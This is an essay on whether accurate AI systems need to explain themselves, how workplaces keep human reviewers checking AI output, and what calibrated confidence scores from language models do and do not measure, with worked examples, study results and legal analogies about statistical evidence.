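Some philosophers think accuracy is enough. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors may trust a medical system if it is reliable and experts have built and tested it properly. Alex London points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain could harm patients. Maya Krishnan adds that auditors can look for discrimination in a system's results without understanding how it works.

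In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (*Minds and Machines*, 2026), Buijsman accepts their focus on outcomes but disputes the conclusion. Patients and applicants are affected by the final decision, which is usually made by a person using the system, and a more accurate system doesn't always improve that decision. In a 2023 study by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice that was right 86% of the time. Their accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people without advice, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where it differed from the advice.

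People can also rely on a system too much. In 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate spent less time on the task and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. The better system seems to have made them less careful.

These experiments show that accurate advice can fail to produce accurate decisions, but not that explanations would fix this. Buijsman admits that common kinds of explanation, such as lists of the most influential factors, have brought little or no improvement. He replies that these methods also failed to help people predict what the system would do, so they hadn't really explained it. That is reasonable, but his claim is hard to test if a method counts as an explanation only when it works.

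His positive evidence is limited. It includes two studies of explanations designed to make checking easier, one of which is the maze study that Fok and Weld also cite. It also includes a 2024 study by Nicolas Spatola, in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only the chatbot's answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. Together, these results are stronger evidence for explanations that help someone check an answer than for explanations in general.

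Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes later, both when someone like Sam disputes a decision and when a developer repairs a system that has failed. Sometimes people can work out the cause from the errors alone, without an explanation. When Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light, the moon's shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious.

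Fok and Weld's discussion of reliance supports the other side on one point. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system is right 99.999% of the time, she should normally defer to the system, even without an explanation. Following its advice would still be sensible if the advice turned out to be wrong. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

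He proposes no longer asking people to approve or reject a system's verdict. One sepsis system suggests which tests would reduce a doctor's uncertainty, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the results. At a health insurer, software pays the straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI advice. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read the images independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. The manufacturer could similarly have the assistant list every clause that mentions prices and leave the conclusion to a lawyer, though she would still need a way to find clauses missing from the list.

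### When there is more work than people can review

Even a careful reviewer has limited time. Software companies offer the best evidence on this because they record who reviewed what. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can comment on and approve before merging them into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer using AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total grew by a factor of 3.1 and its pool of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

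The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were roughly 310 by the end, so the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

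The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) also fell a little. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is weak evidence, because it would also stay high if reviewers had stopped looking closely. Reverts are more informative, because careless review should let through more changes that someone later has to undo.

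But a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Reverts can miss a security hole that nobody has found, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain next year. The percentage also depends on the total number of pull requests. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but other work grew faster. The flat rates are compatible with good automated review, with AI code that needed little correction, and with human review that had never caught many defects. They aren't enough to tell which explanation is true, or to rule out damage that takes longer to appear.

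One company with unlimited AI budgets is an unusual case, but other studies found some of the same signs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found fewer human comments per thousand lines for both AI-assisted and other changes. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

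*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gives a less worrying picture. The median project merged almost no pull requests without review, whether a person or an AI agent had written them, though a few projects that skip review on a large scale would barely change the median. Among projects that did skip reviews, agents' work went unreviewed at a rate of 69% for tests but 25% for bug fixes, which suggests that these projects saved human attention for riskier changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than people's did but were merged faster.

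Another way to save attention is to examine the system instead of each output. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American courts defer to government agencies that have audited their AI tools to a set standard. One audit can cover many decisions, so the work of oversight could grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The manufacturer could learn from an audit how often the assistant misreads contracts, but somebody would still have to find the misread ones.

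### Making sure that reviewers look

An owner can track how often reviewers override the system. A rate near zero may mean that nobody is checking or that the system is nearly always right. A higher rate is also ambiguous. Suppose the assistant gets 80 of 1,000 contract readings wrong and the lawyers override 80. If only 20 of the overridden readings were wrong, the lawyers let 60 errors through and rejected 60 correct readings. In the hotel review study, people often overrode the system, with no gain in accuracy. To interpret the rate, the owner needs someone to independently determine the correct answers for a sample of both accepted and rejected readings.

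Seeding known errors measures detection more directly. The owner mixes a few deliberately wrong answers into the work and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. If lawyers catch 15 of 20 planted errors and also find 30 real ones, the estimated total of real errors is

$$30 \times \frac{20}{15} = 40$$

so about 10 remain. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A wrong clause number is much easier to find than a missing cap, so planting only wrong numbers would make the reviewers look too good. The owner also has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

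The experiments by Kim, Palod and their colleagues used deliberately chosen wrong answers in much the same way, and showed that the method can reveal over-reliance. But half the answers in those experiments were wrong, and a reviewer who sees one error in fifty may be less alert. Neither experiment tested whether regularly planting wrong answers makes people more careful at work.

Requiring reviewers to write their own reasons should make it harder to approve an answer without thinking. It is related to cognitive forcing, the practice of designing a task so that people have to engage with it before they decide. Fok and Weld note that this can improve accuracy but takes more time and effort. The evidence comes mostly from short experiments, and it doesn't establish that a standing rule about written reasons would work. A busy reviewer could paste the same sentence every time or ask a model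 to write it. More writing also doesn't necessarily lead to more correction. In He and colleagues' study, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones but didn't go through more rounds of revision.

A reviewer who reads the system's argument first may simply repeat it, but one who commits to an answer first may defend it too stubbornly, as the people judging hotel reviews seem to have done. As a compromise, the manufacturer could have the lawyer list, before she sees the assistant's answer, the clauses that could limit a price increase. She would then have a reason to look for clause 22, and a colleague could check her list against the contract.

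## What a calibrated confidence score measures

A lawyer needs time to check a reading of clause 14, but the buyer can read the assistant's 92% confidence score in a second. If the score showed which answers were likely to be wrong, the buyer could send only those to the lawyer, but calibration alone doesn't guarantee that the score will show this.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often answers are correct, means that for every score *p* a system gives,

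$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

The formula doesn't require the system to give different scores to different answers.

### Two calibrated systems

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 claims are true. System A gives every claim a score of 70%. System B gives half of the claims a score of 95%, and 95% of those are true. It gives the other half a score of 45%, and 45% of those are true. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but A's scores don't distinguish true claims from false ones.

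The difference matters when someone has to decide what to check. If the lawyers have time to check 500 claims, A's scores give them no reason to choose one claim over another, and a random selection would contain about 150 of the 300 false ones. With B's scores, they would check the half marked 45%, which contains 275 of the false ones.

The most common measure of calibration can't detect this difference. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

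$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B*<sub>*m*</sub> is the set of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the number of answers. A and B both have an ECE of zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a system can push its ECE towards zero just by always stating its overall accuracy, as A does.

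The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a system gives half its answers a score of 60%, and 80% of those answers are correct. It gives the other half a score of 80%, and 60% of those are correct. If one bin covers everything above 50%, the average score and the accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. If the two scores fall in separate bins, the ECE is 0.20.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

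$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. B scores 0.0475 on its confident half and 0.2475 on the other, an average of 0.1475. If a system gives score *p*<sub>*k*</sub> to *n*<sub>*k*</sub> claims, of which a share *ȳ*<sub>*k*</sub> are true, and *ȳ* is the share of true claims overall, the Brier score splits into three parts:

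$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.1475 |

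The base-rate term depends only on the claims, so B's advantage comes entirely from its resolution, which is how far its scores separate true claims from false ones.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the lowest (best) expected score by reporting their true belief. If a forecaster believes a claim has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

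Many studies separately measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for A, no better than chance, and about 0.80 for B. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, subtracting 30 points from all of B's scores would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration.

### Where the number comes from

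A language model has no single internal measure of confidence, so someone has to choose how to obtain a score. The four common methods fail in different ways.

The first method uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. A model can express one answer in many wordings, such as "the supplier may raise prices" and "price increases are allowed". Each wording gets only part of the probability, so a low figure may reflect the number of possible wordings rather than doubt about the answer. Written reasoning can have the opposite effect and inflate the figure. If a model's chain of thought ends with "the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, and its probability mostly measures how likely the model is to repeat itself. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that the models it tested gave their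 final decision a probability extremely close to 1 in almost every sample, whether the decision was right or wrong.

A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any commercial model, but models tend to use only a few values, mostly high ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers to each of many mathematics questions from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below one half, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones. When they trained one of the models with a reward for calibrated numbers, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't improve, so it moved towards system A rather than system B.

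The third method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the confidence. Grouping by meaning solves the problem of different wordings, but the method requires 50 runs per question. It also measures only consistency, so if the contract assistant misreads clause 2 the same way every time, the confidence will be 100% even though the answer is wrong.

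The last method trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. The pretrained model already seems to contain a signal the probe could use. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to state its confidence mainly improves how it puts this existing signal into words. However, the raw output of some probes is only a distance from the line separating correct from incorrect answers. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), such distances are not meaningful measures of confidence until someone converts them using cases with known answers. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a manufacturer using another company's model normally doesn't have. A probe trained on trivia may also not work on contracts.

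An owner with enough settled cases can correct any of these scores afterwards. For example, if answers scored 92% have been right three times in four, the owner can display 75% instead. This repairs calibration for cases of that kind, but it can't add resolution, because two answers with the same original score will still have the same corrected score.

### How well calibrated recent models are

Owners usually can't look up a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

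Independent tests mostly find that models are overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy was 79%.

The average doesn't show how strongly difficulty affects calibration. In one test, the models guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables supplied the real probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the real figure was 9.6%. For twenty years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Psychologists find the same overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones in people, and call it the hard-easy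 effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, because confidence that only loosely follows accuracy will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones.

Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. One of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being among the most recent. These scores partly reflect how many questions a model got right, so they don't rank the models on calibration alone.

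One group of questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually identified their answers as guesses and gave 25% confidence. Unfamiliar questions that look answerable are more dangerous, and open problems in mathematics are an extreme case.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They then had it try to settle them. After they removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained, of which the model had solved nine.

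| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that rating every conjecture at 50% would have produced. But the AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures rated 75% or higher included four of the nine that the model solved, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with those 17. The scores have some resolution but very poor calibration, the reverse of system A.

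The study's nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely. The study also exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because the model picked the conjectures to which it gave the highest estimates, and many estimates in a list selected that way will be too high by chance. This selection could hardly explain the whole gap between 61.7% and 10.3%, but an owner who looks only at a system's most confident answers can expect some of the same effect.

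Training after pretraining probably causes some of this overconfidence. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same difference in more than 650 evaluations of four families of models. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated when confidence was measured by agreement among answers, while models with further training were often overconfident.

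They also offer an explanation. Pretraining penalises a model according to the probability it gave the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would reduce the penalty, so a well-trained model should already have done so, provided it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Rewarding correct answers adds no such penalty for overconfidence, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 99%. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training with such rewards made Alibaba's Qwen3-8B more accurate but raised its calibration error on competition mathematics from 0.312 to 0.362.

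Written reasoning can also break calibration, because a model that has to work out a problem can't predict its answer in advance. The result can be underconfidence as well as overconfidence. When pretrained models reasoned step by step through school arithmetic, their most common answer was the right one, but they gave so many other answers that the agreement among them was too low.

### What a guarantee covers

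An owner who prefers a guarantee to a track record can get that guarantee from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a score.

Suppose the manufacturer collects 99 contract questions with settled answers. For each, it records how badly the correct answer fitted the model's expectations, for instance one minus the probability the model gave it. It sorts these 99 misfit values from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as a threshold. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer whose misfit is at or below the threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls within the first 90 is at least 90%. In general, for an error rate *α* that the owner chooses,

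$$P\bigl(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\bigr) \geq 1-\alpha$$

where *C*(*X*<sub>new</sub>) is the set of answers returned for the new question and *Y*<sub>new</sub> is the correct one.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the model is, because a poor model returns larger sets. If the assistant's set contains "may raise prices", "may not" and "may, up to a cap", the guarantee still holds, but the buyer doesn't know which answer is correct.

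The more serious limit is that the 90% is an average over questions. If 80% of the firm's contracts are standard, the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of those and only 70% of the unusual ones, and still reach 90% overall. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with questions about inventions and landmarks, where the ordinary method met its target for the two categories together but not for each one. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) warns that performance can be systematically worse on the most safety-critical examples.

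Statisticians can extend the guarantee to groups named in advance, such as contracts with a price cap. But *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that with a limited number of cases, an exact guarantee for each individual question is impossible without strong assumptions. Any of these guarantees can also fail if the questions change, as *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) acknowledges of its own method. For example, a firm that starts buying from suppliers in another country would need to collect new settled cases.

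These limits stem from the reference-class problem, an old difficulty in the philosophy of probability. A single claim belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the definition of calibration doesn't determine which class matters.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, for example, Sánchez (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 41 questions about financial documents, asking each question three times and supplying only the relevant documents. The model answered 82.9% correctly. It was right every time on questions that required two linked look-ups and 66.7% of the time on those that required five, though only seven questions required five. Someone with a question that requires five look-ups could truthfully quote either 82.9% or 66.7% as the model's accuracy.

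The narrower class usually seems more relevant, but it contains fewer cases. The manufacturer could count only readings of price clauses, then only those in contracts with a special definition of "charges", then only those from this supplier. If it narrowed the class to clause 14 alone, it would have no track record to use.

A calibrated score has the same problem, because it is a frequency in one class, the answers that received the same score. System A gives 70% to a claim from the half that system B marks 45%. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, so calibration doesn't make either one the right probability for that claim.

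### Becoming calibrated without knowing anything

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days, provided the forecaster chooses forecasts partly at random. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result couldn't be true.

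The randomness is essential because an adversary could exploit a fixed forecasting rule. Suppose the adversary knows the rule and controls the weather. They can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts stay badly wrong forever. But if the forecaster draws each forecast at random between, say, 45% and 55%, the adversary has to choose the weather before seeing the draw and can no longer base the weather on the forecast.

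Hart's proof treats the situation as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker":

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster could work out each day's probability of rain and announce it, rounded to one of *N* evenly spaced values. Over enough days, the frequency of rain after each forecast would come close to the forecast.
2. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a good reply.
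3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games with finitely many options in which players may randomise. It implies that if one player has a good enough reply to every strategy of the other, then that player has a single strategy that does equally well against all of them.
4. The forecaster can therefore use that single strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

With *N* possible forecasts, the expected calibration error is at most 1/*N* after *N*³ days. For ten possible forecasts, that means an expected error of at most ten percentage points after 1,000 days.

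The forecaster does need to learn each day whether it rained. The method uses a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and it doesn't guarantee any resolution. If rain is unpredictable but falls on 70% of days, a calibrated forecaster can do no better than system A. A forecaster can therefore have a good calibration record while knowing nothing about the subject, which matters for whether such a score can justify a belief. The theorem doesn't show that this is true of any actual model, and a high AUROC would be evidence that it isn't.

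### Calibrated models and false facts

Calibration itself seems to cause some errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated pretrained language model must produce some false statements, even if its training text contains none.

They use "calibrated" in a different sense, to mean that a model generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in real writing. For example, statements that the model produces with a probability of one in a million should each account, on average, for one in a million statements in real text. The buyer's 92% instead concerns whether an answer is correct.

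The theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Real writing constantly includes new facts of this kind, so a model that imitates it must also write things that were not in its training text. But the model can't tell which unseen lunches really happened, and far more are false than true, so nearly all of its new ones will be false. To estimate how much of real writing is new in this sense, Kalai and Vempala use a method from the 1950s that counts the facts appearing exactly once in the training data. In its simplest form, the result is that with a probability of at least 99%,

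$$H \geq M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{W} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

*H* is the rate at which the model generates false facts. *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by *n*, the number of documents. *F*/*W* is the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. The last two terms are usually tiny. If *M* is 0.40 and the miscalibration is 0.05, at least about 35% of the facts of this kind that the model generates will be false.

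The proof assumes a simplified setting, with no prompt and at most one fact per document, and it doesn't show that a finished product must state false facts. In later work at OpenAI, Kalai, Vempala and their co-authors state that such errors are inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining. Developers can train a model to withhold facts it is unsure of. This makes the model less calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it no longer writes as people do, but it could still attach well-calibrated confidence scores to the answers it does give.

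The theorem also doesn't apply to arithmetic, to facts that appear many times in the training data, or to reading clause 14. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no clear statistical reason why a model must make things up when it works from a supplied document, since checking its output against the document could filter out the errors.

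## Whether calibrated confidence can count as justification

Suppose the manufacturer tests its assistant on several hundred settled contract questions and finds that answers marked 92% are right 92 times in 100. The buyer still hasn't seen why clause 14 would let the supplier raise its prices. Philosophers disagree about whether such a score gives her enough justification. Part of the disagreement comes from failing to separate what she may believe, what she may do, and what she could say if someone objected.

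### The case for relying on a reliable system

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a usually accurate process produced it. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but when they see a chair they have good grounds for believing that it is there. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency: Computational Reliabilism as an Externalist Epistemology of Algorithms*, applies this view to software, so that a person can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing how the algorithm works. On his account, the person is justified if and only if a reliable system produced the output, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time.

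Durán counts a system as reliable only if it tends to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so a good record isn't enough. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated while knowing nothing about the weather, and such a forecaster would not qualify as reliable on its record alone. To show that a system has this tendency, its users point to "reliability indicators", which Durán sorts into three groups.

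| Indicator | What it covers | What the manufacturer might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Data handling, validation, error rates, tolerance of new kinds of input | Results on settled contract questions, including unusual contracts |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge, and use of accepted concepts and theories | Lawyers' involvement in deciding what counts as a price cap |
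| Social construction of reliability | Replication, criticism and acceptance by the relevant communities | Outside lawyers who have repeated the tests and disputed the results |

People trust microscopes for similar reasons. Their makers apply the laws of optics, their users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can dispute what someone claims to have seen.

One of Durán's examples shows why he asks for all three. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It separated the two groups very well, with an AUROC of 0.954. Durán denies that this justified calling anyone a criminal, because the network used only facial features and had no connection to what psychologists, social scientists and lawyers know about crime. Calibrating its scores would not have supplied that connection. So even a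 leading defender of reliabilism about algorithms doesn't think accurate numbers are enough for justification.

His favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. It worked from a map of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs, so its proposal drew on accepted biology. Another researcher warned that the drug could make some patients more vulnerable to other viruses. The team largely accepted the warning for patients with weak immune systems, and further laboratory tests supported the original proposal.

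Durán admits that his indicators can conflict and that he has no general rule for weighing them. Two firms could therefore examine the same contract assistant, agree on every indicator and still disagree about whether it is reliable.

Unlike the indicators, which support the system as a whole, a calibrated score measures its reliability case by case, so the buyer can rely on answers marked 92% and send those marked 60% to a lawyer. Few human experts keep records that would allow this. The strongest case for relying on the score is therefore that the buyer has a reliable system, evidence that it is reliable, and a measure of how reliable it is for answers like this one.

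### Authorising a system without explaining it

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that evidence about a model's internals is useful but shouldn't decide whether anyone may deploy the model. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

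For AI systems, Konrad and colleagues propose "calibrated verification", which has six requirements:

- The authorisation covers a stated use.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- Someone monitors the system after release.
- A named party is accountable for it.
- The people it affects can obtain reasons and appeal.
- The deployer has set out in advance when and how to withdraw it.

If *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 when deployment *d* meets requirement *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the overall result is the lowest of the six values:

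$$\text{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

A system that meets five requirements but gives people no way to appeal therefore scores 0, however accurate it is. The standard is demanding. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States (9.0%) had a prospective study of performance after release.

They tie authorisation to a stated use because models can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In a field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial problem, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Similarly, a confidence score that the manufacturer has tested on price clauses may be unreliable for termination clauses.

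The word "calibrated" can mislead here, because a confidence score is not one of the six requirements, and the fifth requires that people can obtain reasons. The proposal is a good argument against making deployment wait for an account of a model's internals, but it doesn't support giving people a number in place of reasons. Similarly, a patient who can't see how a surgeon's mind works can still ask why she needs the operation.

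### An accurate system against one that gives reasons

Philosophers who want AI systems to show why a decision is correct use an example to challenge reliabilism. Algorithm A is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, while algorithm B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument for each answer. When the two disagree, A seems the obvious one to trust, unless B's argument reveals a fact that undermines A's answer, which philosophers call a defeater. In that case, A's answer is probably among the 1% it gets wrong, and A's excellent record is no reason to ignore the defeater.

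A calculation shows how much B's argument has to achieve. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the two systems make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is A is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.20}{0.99 \times 0.20 + 0.01 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.198}{0.206} \approx 0.96$$

Before anyone reads B's argument, the odds are about 25 to 1 in favour of A. The argument can reverse those odds only if the reader is rarely convinced by arguments for wrong answers. Suppose she accepts 90% of B's arguments when B is right and 30% when B is wrong. A convincing argument then cuts A's odds to a third, and A is still the better bet, at about 89%. If she accepts only 2% when B is wrong, a convincing argument makes B the better bet, at about 65%.

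Real readers may be much closer to the first case. When given one-sided arguments, people in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. At those rates, an argument from B would lower the probability that A is right only from 96% to 95%. Experts might do better, but the figures support the reliabilist's reply that reasons can mislead.

Defenders of reasons answer that an owner needn't choose, because an accurate system can also give arguments. They add that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than at building a sound one themselves. How much better depends on what they can check in the argument. Suppose A answers that the supplier may raise its prices by 9%, and B answers that it may not, because clause 22 caps increases at 5%. The lawyer can read clause 22 in the contract. If it contains that cap and applies to these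 goods, A is wrong, whatever its record. The example therefore supports reasons that someone can check much more than it supports reasons in general.

The 92% doesn't allow such a check. If the assistant has overlooked clause 22, the buyer can't tell from the score, and she has nothing to read that might lead her to the clause.

### The prisoner refused parole

A prisoner refused parole because of a psychiatrist's prediction wants to know what makes him dangerous now. If the board released him instead, the public would want to know what had changed. Neither could find the answer in the psychiatrist's record of predictions, even an excellent one, because it consists of facts about other prisoners.

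He also has little to contest when the board relies on the psychiatrist's record. If the board said that he had stopped attending treatment, he could produce the attendance sheets. But if it says only that the psychiatrist is usually right, he has to show either that the record is wrong, which would take hundreds of other people's files, or that he is an exception, which is hard to argue without knowing what the psychiatrist thinks is true of him. He would have the same problem with a calibrated score, because an 88% risk of reoffending may be accurate for people with that score without including any statement about him that he could deny.

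The obvious reply is that people often accept experts' judgements on the basis of their record. Patients trust radiologists whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and some philosophers complain that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. This reply is strongest when the person chose the expert and can seek a second opinion. The prisoner has neither option, and the decision takes away his liberty. The patient can also ask the radiologist what she saw on the scan, so the patient doesn't have to rely on the record alone.

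### Bare statistics in court

Courts have faced a version of this problem for decades. In an example from 1977, the organisers of an event find far more people in the stadium than bought tickets. Suppose only 80 of the 1,000 spectators paid. If the organisers sue a spectator chosen at random, the probability that he got in without paying is 92%, well above the "more likely than not" standard that civil cases usually require. Yet it seems wrong to find against him on that evidence, because the same evidence would let the organisers win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 80 who paid.

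Thomson (1986) discusses a real 1945 Massachusetts case in which a negligently driven bus had harmed a Mrs Smith on Main Street. Her evidence against the defendant was that it had the only franchise for a bus line there, and she lost. In Thomson's own version, a cab causes an accident and the Red Cab company operates 60% of the cabs in town. Philosophers are reluctant to hold Red Cab liable, and Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments and named it the Wells effect.

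Enoch and Spectre's *Statistical Resentment* compares two cases against the Blue Bus Company. In one, the evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses in town. In the other, it is an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time. The law readily relies on the witness, but finding the company liable because of its share of the buses seems unacceptable, so the problem with the statistical evidence isn't simply that the probability is too low. According to Enoch and Fisher's *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, courts often treat statistical evidence as inadmissible even when it makes a claim just as probable as individual evidence would.

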